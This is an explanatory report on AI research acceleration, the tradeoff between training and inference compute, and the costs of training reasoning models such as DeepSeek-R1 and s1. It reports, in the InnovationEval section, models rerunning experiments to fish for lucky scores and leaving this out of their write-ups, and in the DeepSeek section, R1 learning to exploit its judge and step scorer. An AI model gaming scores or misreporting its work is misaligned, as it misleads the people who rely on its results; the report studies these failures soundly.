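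In this model, ten times as much research effort produces only about twice the progress, because the company still has to test the ideas on a limited number of chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, adds that a company whose researchers suddenly work much faster has a strong reason to buy more compute for their experiments. He uses a similar formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, in which doubling progress takes 3.5 times the labour if experiment compute stays the same, but only twice the labour if compute also doubles. Once he counts the likely growth in R&D compute, AI's share of the speed-up drops below half.

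METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up, but Tadepalli's argument is about the compute for experiments. Whichever view is closer to the truth, a small team would get much less out of the same AI assistants because it would have far fewer chips to test ideas on. It could also run fewer assistants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that AI companies run their systems with "like 10,000x more compute" than outsiders do. The figure is offhand, but the companies surely do use more compute.

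### Tests of AI systems as researchers

Speeding up human researchers is different from replacing them. Outside tests suggest AI systems can already improve things that a program can score automatically but are much worse at deciding what to try.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in work for a research fellowship at Anthropic, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in a model, such as deception and flattery, all of which existing benchmarks can measure. The best methods reduced the behaviour substantially and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 attempts by 18 models to speed up the training of a small language model. Each ran for up to eight days on eight GPUs, or about 1,500 GPU-hours, which a small team could afford once or twice. Prime Intellect, an AI company, isn't sure that methods from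 this kind of contest would carry over to real training runs, which is the same problem of scale that Davidson raises.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, the hardest test so far of whether AI can produce a new method. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, and asked each to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Sol nor Fable had seen that technique.

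GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, apparently by reworking older methods. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time it got 15%. Fable 5 got no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out. A team that used these models as researchers would have had to check all their work.

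Newer models had probably read about the human technique in training but still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a partial reconstruction. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to build the technique and gave up after a few bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's text. So the models had trouble making it work even when they had the idea. InnovationEval has covered only one technique so far. Owen and Bye think that models a year older would have done far worse.

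Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested a less well-defined task. They gave an AI agent the research questions from two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the agent's write-ups as if for a conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how a model that works with tables can detect changes in its data. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, web access, GPU time and $3,000 to spend on running the model.

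Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all of the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and a lot of debugging, although nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey question about this had expected them to get stuck in errors. The papers failed because the agents used poor judgement. They tried their most ambitious ideas on small datasets and dropped them within ten hours. In the personas run, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and left the weak experiments as they were. A second system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, failed in much the same way on one of the questions.

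Both main runs ended with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. This counts against the idea that a company can simply buy research with inference compute, since these agents had more than they could use. A richer company could run thousands of agents and keep only the best paper, much as OpenAI did with o1's exam answers, but only if it had a checker that could recognise good research. The agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, and since all the drafts were bad, Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether it recognises quality or rejects everything.

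Their study is small, and the graders had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. They also say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended questions like these, as opposed to steady improvement on measures a computer can score. If most progress comes from steady improvement, the leaders can already buy it, and METR's finding at Anthropic is about what one would expect. If the occasional open-ended discovery matters more, as Sutskever believes, a small team can still have good judgement, which a rich team can't get by running more models.

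Later evidence hasn't settled the question. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a METR note from August, found that public discoveries of software vulnerabilities had sped up sharply and those of mathematical results somewhat. Public discoveries of optimisations hadn't sped up dramatically, though companies may be keeping theirs secret. METR's newest tests are in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, from late November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some tasks but remain weaker on those that need judgement. METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI, the kind of cheap but valuable work that Brown recommends to academics, and its staff found none of them useful.

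## How much training extra thinking can replace

A small team can make up for limited hardware with good judgement, and also by taking a model somebody else trained and letting it think for longer. If enough thinking could make up for any amount of missing training, a team with a modest budget could match frontier models on the few problems it cares about. If thinking stops helping after a while, whoever trains the largest models keeps an advantage that others can't make up for at inference.

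### Curves of equal performance

The tradeoff between training and inference can be drawn as a chart, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per query on the vertical axis. Each curve joins the combinations that produce the same score. A lightly trained model that reasons for a long time can be on the same curve as a heavily trained one that answers quickly.

The curves are roughly L-shaped. On the left, a curve is almost vertical because a model with too little training never reaches the score, however long it thinks. Along the bottom, it is almost flat because a model needs some minimum of computation to answer at all, even with more training. A developer can reduce one kind of compute without a disproportionate increase in the other only near the bend.

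Long before language models, some game-playing programs relied more on computation during play and others more on training. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) note in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions per second, guided by hand-written rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo examined orders of magnitude fewer, even though Go is more complex than chess, because its trained networks picked out the promising moves.

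Villalobos and Atkinson estimated the tradeoff curves for several techniques in a 2023 report for Epoch AI, a year before OpenAI released o1. The table gives the largest tradeoff they found for each technique within the region where the exchange rate is better than six to one.

| Technique | Training compute | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training a smaller model on more text | 16 times more | 5 times less |
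| Pruning (deleting unimportant parameters and retraining) | about 10 times more | about 10 times less |
| Searching ahead in a board game | up to 40 times, either way | up to 40 times, either way |
| Repeated sampling, answers costly to check | 10 times less | 28 times more |
| Repeated sampling, answers cheap to check | 1,000 times less | 1,000,000 times more |
| Chain of thought | no estimate | no estimate |

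Pruning and training a smaller model on more text both cut inference by spending more on training, so they don't help a team that is short of training compute. The smaller-model case does make it easy to see why the curves bend, though. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, and producing one token takes about 2N. The loss is approximately

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where E is the loss no model can avoid, and A, B, a and b are constants that researchers fit to data. With fewer parameters each token is cheaper to produce, but the A term grows. The developer can make up for that by training on more text, which shrinks the B term. Once E and the A term together exceed the loss the developer is aiming for, no amount of text will help, and the curve has reached its straight part.

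Villalobos and Atkinson trained programs of different sizes to play the board game Hex and varied how many positions each examined before moving. Among weak players, a program with a tenth of the training needed about 40 times as much search to play equally well. Among strong players, a program with a fortieth of the training needed only about 13 times as much search. Close to perfect play, a program needed plenty of both, so neither could replace the other.

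Repeated sampling can replace far more training than other methods can, but only where a computer can easily check answers, such as by running tests on a program or verifying a formal proof. The model can then keep trying until something works. Where checking takes a lot of effort, someone has to pick out a few candidates, and repeated sampling can replace only a factor of ten in training compute.

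Villalobos and Atkinson concluded from these cases that, as a rule of thumb, a developer could cut training compute by a factor of about ten on most language tasks by using 10 to 100 times more compute for each inference. They excluded tasks that depend on specific facts or narrow skills, such as knowing which words rhyme. Combining techniques might cut training compute by a factor of 100 to 1,000, but not more, because similar techniques interfere with each other. They had no figure for chain of thought, which reasoning models rely on, so applying their rule to those models was a guess by analogy.

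### Why developers spend on both

If swaps like these are available, a company with many customers shouldn't use far more of one kind of compute than the other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from early 2024, starts from the apparent coincidence that a year of inference at OpenAI took roughly as much compute as training a large model. OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Developers were training large models on about 10 trillion tokens, and each training token takes about three times as much compute as a generated one.

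Suppose a company uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference, and can cut either tenfold by using ten times as much on the other. If it raises training to 10 units, inference falls to 10. The total drops from 101 units to 20, and customers get the same quality.

More generally, suppose that saving β orders of magnitude of training compute costs α orders of magnitude of inference compute (an order of magnitude is a factor of ten). A company that spends T on training and I on inference can move a distance t along the curve, which changes its total to

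T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt)

The company spends least on compute when βT = αI, so training should get a share α/(α + β) of the compute. That share is half if the exchange rate is even, and two thirds if cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 100 times as much inference compute. For one kind of compute to get ten times as much as the other, the exchange rate would have to be about ten to one in orders of magnitude, and none of the 2023 estimates is close to that.

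The argument fails if a company has already made every available trade between training and inference, or if it misjudges how many people will use its model. It also assumes many queries, so a research group that runs relatively few should instead get as much as it can out of inference. Villalobos and Atkinson expected companies to sell versions of their models that are cheap to run, and to reserve stronger, more expensive versions for a few customers or their own research.

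### Evidence from reasoning models

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) tested these ideas on recent models. He did the work during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose governance team has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP until developers can build superintelligence safely. He wanted to know whether someone could get around such a ban by letting a smaller model think for longer.

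He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis and matched them to Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. He used four benchmarks: the AIME, GPQA Diamond (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard academic questions) and a test of reasoning over long documents. He then sorted the runs into eight bands by token count and averaged the ten best scores in each band.

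For models from every half-year he examined, scores rose by less and less as the number of tokens increased, then levelled off or fell. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they could use more tokens before levelling off. But the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend over time.

Each band contains different models, so this isn't quite the same as watching one model think for longer. Some models in the highest bands may have used many tokens because they were stuck. Scores also can't go above 100%, so an exam on which the best models score close to that will produce a plateau however long they think. The plateaus are probably real, since they also appear on harder tests, but the data can't show exactly where a given model would stop improving.

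To estimate how much extra thinking can replace training, Ruiloba Portilla counted the tokens that models needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models with about 10²⁵ FLOP of training needed 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth of that training needed 1.6 million. That is 14.4 times as many tokens, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though he reports 1.4, which would be 25 times as many. Both figures fall within the one to two orders of magnitude that Villalobos and Atkinson predicted, so the error doesn't affect his conclusion.

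Tokens also aren't the same as compute, as he acknowledges. Models trained with less compute are usually smaller, so they use fewer FLOP per token. Villalobos and Atkinson found that the compute for a single inference is roughly the square root of the training compute. By this rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute uses about a third as many FLOP per token, so the 14-fold gap in tokens shrinks to about 4.5-fold in compute. Actual models vary a lot around the rule, so the true figure could be twice as high.

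The other uncertainties are larger. He grouped models into bands of training compute half an order of magnitude wide, so an apparent tenfold difference between two groups could be anything from 3 to 30 times. The training compute figures for most closed models are outside estimates. Models in the higher bands may have had better training methods as well as more compute. It seems fair to conclude that, on one science exam and over a limited range, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs roughly ten times as much inference compute to get the same score.

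That would save a lot of compute for anyone with few queries. In the pessimistic case, the lighter model uses 14 times as many tokens and the same compute per token. If the heavier model uses 10¹⁴ FLOP per answer, the lighter one uses about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ more. Training it took 9 × 10²⁴ fewer FLOP, so it uses less compute in total until it has answered about 7 billion queries. ChatGPT was getting that many in a week in early 2025, while a research project might never need a million.

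Small teams face a problem because models trained with more compute can also use extra thinking. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train, but it has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), so it needs little more compute per token. It scored higher on every benchmark at every number of tokens.

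How much each model gained from thinking depended on the task. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one for each tenfold increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally gained more from extra tokens than the smaller one on harder benchmarks. Each of these rates comes from just two settings, low and high effort, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

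Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder tasks, but his own comparison implies the opposite. If a larger model benefits more from thinking on hard tasks, then thinking widens its lead over a small model there. The small model can't use thinking to catch up on those tasks, which make up most of frontier research.

His data cover single answers only. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes mathematically what happens when a model draws many answers and a second model picks among them. It uses linear regression, a simple statistical model in which the researchers could control how good the judge was. With a perfect judge that always picks the best of k samples, the error falls in proportion to 1/k², so doubling the samples cuts it to a quarter. With a badly mistaken judge, the error falls at first and then rises, because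 a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the judge rates highly.

They found a similar optimal number of samples when they ran small language models on school maths problems with other models as judges. In their theory, the advantage of inference compute over more training data also shrinks as the task gets harder. Linear regression is much simpler than a frontier model, but the gpt-oss comparison shows the same pattern.

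### How much pre-training a reasoning model saves

Epoch AI estimated how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a ratio it calls the compute-equivalent gain. It plotted the benchmark scores of OpenAI's models against their pre-training compute and fitted an S-shaped curve. It then found the pre-training compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o.

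On GPQA Diamond, reasoning improved results about as much as 9 times more training compute would have. The equivalent multiple was also around 10 on two mathematics benchmarks. The central estimate for Anthropic's Claude models was around 10 too, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more compute to train than the models they came from. It suggests that reasoning may have been a bigger advance than the transformer on these benchmarks. This is good evidence that ideas matter more than hardware, since one idea improved results about as much as ten times the compute would have.

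Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain because it had few models to fit, and some of those may have been trained on the test questions. It also had to guess which base model each reasoning model came from. OpenAI's o3, for instance, may have started from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. The fitted curve also leaves out other improvements in pre-training methods over the same period, so the estimated gain could be too low.

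A "gain" of ten also combines the effects of extra training and longer thinking, since a reasoning model has both. Epoch AI could separate the two because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with extended thinking on or off, and it found that they contributed about equally. If the total is a factor of ten, each is worth a factor of about three. Extended thinking therefore uses 10 to 20 times as many tokens to match the gain from only about three times the pre-training compute.

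That is a worse exchange rate than the GPQA Diamond estimate, though both are too rough for the difference to mean much. For a small team, it matters more that about half of the benefit came from the reasoning training, which somebody has to do before the model can make good use of the extra time.

### When a bigger model is the better buy

A team with a fixed budget may have to choose between teaching a small model to reason and using a larger one that answers directly. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025) compared these options in *Scale or Reason?* They had one large model, Qwen3-235B from the Chinese company Alibaba, answer the same prompts twice, once with reasoning on and once with it off. They then trained small models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one set of answers or the other and tested them on 18 benchmarks. The answers with reasoning were 5 to 20 times longer,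 so generating them and training on them took far more computing.

Models that reasoned did better than models of the same size that didn't in 28 of 40 comparisons. On maths problems without multiple-choice options, a 3-billion-parameter model that reasoned scored 55%, slightly more than a 14-billion-parameter model that didn't.

At equal compute, the larger model without reasoning usually performed better. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model without reasoning matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth of the training compute. On multiple-choice questions about code, models of these two sizes scored similarly, but the smaller one used ten times as much compute at inference. Reasoning was worth the extra compute only on open-ended questions, and only in models with at least 7 billion parameters.

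One reason is that small models waste much of their thinking. Boizard and colleagues found that wrong answers were 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones, because the models pursued approaches that failed or repeatedly restated the problem. They tried cutting off long answers to save compute, but the loss in accuracy offset the savings. Mixing the training data worked better, as the models kept most of the benefit when only the last quarter of the examples included reasoning.

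Their training costs cover only this final stage and leave out pre-training, which Alibaba had already done for the base models. This is appropriate for a team that downloads its models, since the 3-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter base models are both free. For a company that has to pre-train its own, it makes the larger model look cheaper than it is. The results also stop at 14 billion parameters, and the advantage of the larger non-reasoning models was shrinking by then. Frontier models are far larger, so reasoning is probably more worthwhile for them.

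### Tasks that gain little

Thinking longer helps on most benchmarks. Epoch AI compared the average scores of reasoning models and their non-reasoning counterparts on each benchmark in its collection. The reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks, but scored more than 5 percentage points higher on most of the others.

The exceptions include GeoBench, in which a model guesses where a photo was taken, and a test of fiction writing. OpenAI reportedly found that o1-preview, the early version of o1, brought little improvement in personal writing and text editing. Recalling facts is another exception if Villalobos and Atkinson are right, because thinking can't supply a fact the model never learned.

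Epoch AI thinks part of the pattern exists because maths answers are easy to mark, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, but it isn't sure. On AidanBench, which tests open-ended answers, o1 and even the small o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, which is known for its writing and probably took more compute to train.

Most benchmarks use questions with checkable answers because those are the easiest to turn into a test, so the share of real work that gains little from extra thinking is probably higher than 10%. Open-ended research may be part of that share, since the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested failed with money left to spend.

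### Whether training compute fell

People often describe reasoning models as shifting compute from training to inference, and one prominent case fits that description. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5 very likely took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT model had taken more than the one before.

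Epoch AI illustrates the savings with round numbers. If OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training it, the new reasoning methods would give similar performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training, cutting the cost of the final run from $202 million to $22 million.

OpenAI could instead have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, data and compute for the necessary experiments, and was under pressure because Anthropic's models were better at coding. A much bigger pre-training run would also have occupied a huge number of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that a run 100 times the size of GPT-4's would need 800,000 H100s for months. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 386,000 H100s for all its work at the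 end of 2024.

OpenAI saved compute on the final training run but used it elsewhere. Its spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Measured in H100 equivalents, its R&D compute grew even faster. OpenAI used half of its compute for R&D in 2025, and that half was more than twice its total compute a year earlier.

Final runs may have started growing again. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would take more training compute than GPT-4.5, because companies were scaling up post-training so fast that it would soon use as much compute as pre-training. GPT-6 is now out, but OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so the prediction is hard to check. In mid-2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but companies may simply have been disclosing less.

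Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on training and research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI, so inference took 40% of the total. In the first half of 2026 its compute bill was $8.9 billion, and Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of that went on serving customers. If just over half went on R&D, Anthropic spent more on R&D compute in those six months than in all of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

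Inference compute has grown without displacing training compute. Inference's share has not risen steadily, either. It rose at OpenAI between 2024 and 2025 but fell at Anthropic between 2025 and 2026. Before reasoning models existed, Google reported that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy between 2019 and 2021, and Meta reported 65% for a language model in 2022, as Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note. Google and Meta were running many kinds of AI for billions of users, so the comparison with OpenAI and Anthropic is loose.

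These figures fit the argument that a company should spend similar amounts on training and inference only if experiments count as part of the cost of training. Counting them is reasonable, since a company can't make a better model without them, but the original argument covered only the cost of producing a model, and the R&D figures also include experiments and models that were never released. Denain and Wu put final runs at only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. If the share was similar at Anthropic in 2025, it spent six or seven times as much on inference as on final runs.

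Developers have also made the opposite trade, using more training to make each token cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have been shrinking by about 40% a year relative to the size that would give the lowest loss for their training compute. Companies make up for the smaller size by training on more text. A reasoning model can then write long chains of thought without costing too much to run.

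The boundary between training and inference compute is also becoming less clear. During RL a model writes a huge number of chains of thought, and companies count that as training. They can also let a strong model think for a long time, keep its best answers and train the next model on them. Ord has suggested that a developer could repeat this cycle to get steadily better models of about the same size. Ruiloba Portilla finds that the conditions for it are in place because models have become so cheap to run, but he can't tell from public data whether any company is doing it. If companies are doing it, those with the most inference compute will also have the best training data.

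## What it costs to train a model to reason

A small team can pay for extra reasoning one query at a time, but someone must first train the model to use it well. The team can run reinforcement learning (RL) itself, train its model to imitate one that has already been through RL, or do both. Among the models below with known costs, this training cost between about $14 and $294,000, excluding the base model.

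### Learning from problems with checkable answers

DeepSeek gave one of the fullest public accounts of the process in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The company started from its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and collected problems that a program can mark, such as maths problems with a known answer and programming problems with a set of tests. Training then repeated the same loop thousands of times:

1. The model writes 16 rollouts for a problem. They differ because it picks its tokens partly at random.
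2. A program scores each rollout. A correct answer earns a reward and a wrong one earns nothing. Rollouts that put the reasoning and the answer in the required format earn a separate reward.
3. The algorithm compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group of 16. The difference, divided by the group's standard deviation (a measure of how much the rewards vary), is the rollout's advantage.
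4. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and the tokens in rollouts with a negative advantage become less likely.

For a rollout with reward r, step 3 is

advantage = (r − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 rollouts are correct, and we ignore the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, no rollout differs from the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, although those rollouts take as much compute as any others. Step 4 also limits how much the algorithm can gain from changing a token's probability in a single update, and penalises the model for drifting too far from an earlier copy of itself.

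Other developers adopted a simpler form of RL from DeepSeek, called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The older standard method trains a second network to estimate how well an attempt should go. GRPO doesn't need that network because it compares each attempt with the average score of a group of attempts at the same problem.

The first model that DeepSeek trained this way, R1-Zero, went through 10,400 updates on 512 rollouts each, or about 5.3 million rollouts. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek gave it no examples of good reasoning, but during training its chains of thought grew longer, and it began to check its results and try other approaches. The word "wait" became common in its chains after about 8,000 updates. Around then, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout to 65,536 tokens, and both the score and the length jumped. RL therefore gets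 more expensive as the model improves, because the model writes more on every attempt.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and ran RL again. It then trained on about 800,000 selected answers and finished with a shorter round of RL that also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

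All of this depends on reliable grading. Where no program could check an answer, DeepSeek used another model to judge it. DeepSeek found that with enough training, the reward kept rising while R1's programming got worse, because R1 had learned to exploit the judge's flaws. It therefore used the judge only in the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 updates. DeepSeek also tried to score the individual steps of a chain, which is close to the value function that Sutskever hopes for. But it had trouble defining a step and judging whether an unfinished argument was on track, and the model learned to exploit the scorer as well.

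### Most of the work is inference

Only the last step of the loop changes the model. The first two consist mostly of running models, which is the same work as serving customers. Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, timed a typical step of an RL run at Meta:

| Part of the step | Seconds | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Generating answers to the problems | 300 | 73% |
| Marking the answers with a language model | 85 | 21% |
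| Generating suggestions for how to solve the problems | 18 | 4% |
| Updating the model | 10 | 2% |

Inference took about 98% of the time, but the set-up was unusual. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to suggest approaches to hard maths problems, and a 32-billion-parameter model, which stayed unchanged, tried to use its suggestions. For each problem, the small model wrote eight lists of suggestions and the large one wrote 128 answers per list, for a total of 1,024 answers, and a language model judged each answer. In ordinary RL, the model in training writes its own rollouts and a program does most of the marking, so the update takes a larger share of the time.

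In the ordinary case, training on a token takes about three times as many FLOP as generating it, but each inference FLOP takes three to five times as much chip time as a training FLOP. If the algorithm trains once on each token, generation therefore takes up roughly half to five eighths of the chip time, before counting marking, regular tests of the model's progress, or chips that sit idle while the longest rollouts finish. To allow for this in their cost estimates, Denain and Wu assume that chips reach 15 to 35% of peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in RL, because RL involves so much inference.

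The cost of RL therefore depends mainly on the number of rollouts, their length and the model's number of active parameters. Each R1-Zero rollout took 68 seconds on one GPU and cost about 4 cents. A model of 1.5 billion parameters needs about a twenty-fifth as much computation per token as R1, which has 37 billion active parameters.

Labiad and colleagues also found a way for a group to improve a model it can't train. With 128 attempts per problem, the 32-billion-parameter model solved 19% of a set of 1,000 very hard problems on its own and 39% with suggestions from a small trained model. The suggestions also helped a 70-billion-parameter model from a different company that wasn't used in the training, though by less, from 26% to 34%. They added less than 0.3% to the compute used at inference. But training the small model took a lot of compute for its size, because the group had to run the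 large model so many times.

### Copying a stronger model

Distillation avoids most of this expense. A strong model, the teacher, solves a large set of problems and writes down its reasoning. The team throws away the solutions with wrong answers and trains a smaller model, the student, to predict the rest token by token, as in pre-training. The student doesn't have to find a good line of reasoning by trial and error, and it learns from every token, whereas in RL a rollout of thousands of tokens produces a single score.

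DeepSeek tested this by training six open-weight models, made by Alibaba and Meta, on the 800,000 examples it had used for R1, three quarters of which contained reasoning. The table gives the scores in per cent for five of the models. LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
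| Student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o, for comparison | 9.3 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

None of the students matched the teacher, but even the smallest scored three times as high as GPT-4o on the AIME, though it did much worse on science and programming. Gains from size were large up to 14 billion parameters and small after that. The 70-billion-parameter student, which was based on Meta's Llama instead of Alibaba's Qwen, was no better at maths than the 32-billion one, so the base model matters as well as size.

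DeepSeek also ran RL on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model for over 10,000 updates, without distillation. The resulting model scored 47.0% on the AIME, against 72.6% for the distilled version. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, RL from scratch consistently failed to improve AIME scores because the models repeated themselves as their answers got longer. A later run on a 7-billion-parameter maths model worked, but the model reached only 22.3%.

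DeepSeek didn't publish the cost of training the students, but its other figures allow an estimate. The examples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of 4.3 billion. Three passes through them with a 32-billion-parameter student take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. On an H800 (the GPU DeepSeek used for R1) running at 25% of peak speed, that is about 2,800 GPU-hours, or $5,600 at $2 an hour. The 1.5-billion-parameter student would cost about $260. Generating the examples cost DeepSeek another $10,000. The RL run on the 32-billion-parameter model generated about as many rollouts as R1-Zero's, with a model of similar active size. If the rollouts were also about as long, the run cost somewhere near $200,000, and it produced a worse model than distillation did.

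Distillation is therefore by far the better value for a team that can see a strong model's reasoning, which not every developer allows. The students were cheap to train because DeepSeek had already paid for the teacher. DeepSeek concluded that going beyond what people can do may still take stronger base models and more RL, and its results fit that view.

### What DeepSeek's $294,000 paid for

DeepSeek's figure for R1 covers three items, priced at $2 per GPU-hour on H800s:

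| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| RL for R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The largest omission is the base model. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, cites $5.576 million for the GPU time behind DeepSeek-V3. Adding that brings R1's cost to nearly $5.9 million, of which the reasoning stage was 5%. The reasoning-stage figure also omits salaries, the work of the people who checked examples by hand, and the failed attempts with small models and step-by-step scoring. It leaves out the trial runs that DeepSeek did on a 30-billion-parameter model, using older GPUs, before it was confident enough to scale up. DeepSeek mentions all of these but doesn't give their costs. The rental price also doesn't reflect what it takes to have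 512 H800s available at once, as DeepSeek did for both stages.

The Olmo team makes the same complaint about single dollar figures, including its own. Training its 32-billion-parameter model would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour, but that covers little more than applying a finished recipe. Post-training took about nine days, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings. There is less theory to guide the choice of RL settings, so researchers have to find them by experiment for every base model, and a small team will probably need to budget for several RL runs. Testing also took a larger share of the compute than in pre-training, because reasoning models write long answers.

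The problems a model trains on can also cost a lot. Contest maths comes with answers, but a company that wants to train a model on office work or large software projects has to build simulated workplaces and ways to mark the results. Developers call these RL environments. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. The cheap results below all come from maths, programming and science questions, where checkable problems are plentiful.

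### s1: a thousand examples

The cheapest well-known reasoning model dates from January 2025, a few months after o1. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), mostly at Stanford and the University of Washington, looked for the simplest method that works. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, one of Alibaba's open-weight models, and trained it on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which costs about $14 at $2 per GPU-hour.

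Most of the effort went into choosing the questions. The group collected 59,029, had Gemini answer them all, and dropped any that either of two Qwen models could already solve. It then picked 1,000 from 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning. AIME scores were on average about 30% lower when the 1,000 questions were picked at random, by reasoning length alone or for diversity alone. Training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the chosen 1,000.

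The base model scored 26.7% on the 2024 AIME, and s1 scored 50.0%. Muennighoff and colleagues raised this to 56.7% by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop, which made it think for longer. That score beat o1-preview (44.6%) but not the full o1 (74.4%). On GPQA Diamond, s1 scored 59.6%, compared with 49.0% for the base model and 73.3% for o1-preview.

Only 53.6% of the answers in the training set were correct, so the examples probably taught the model a way of working more than they taught it maths. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which returns to the s1 experiments, concludes that the ability to reason was already latent in the pre-trained model. If so, most of what s1 can do came from Alibaba's pre-training, which cost far more than $14.

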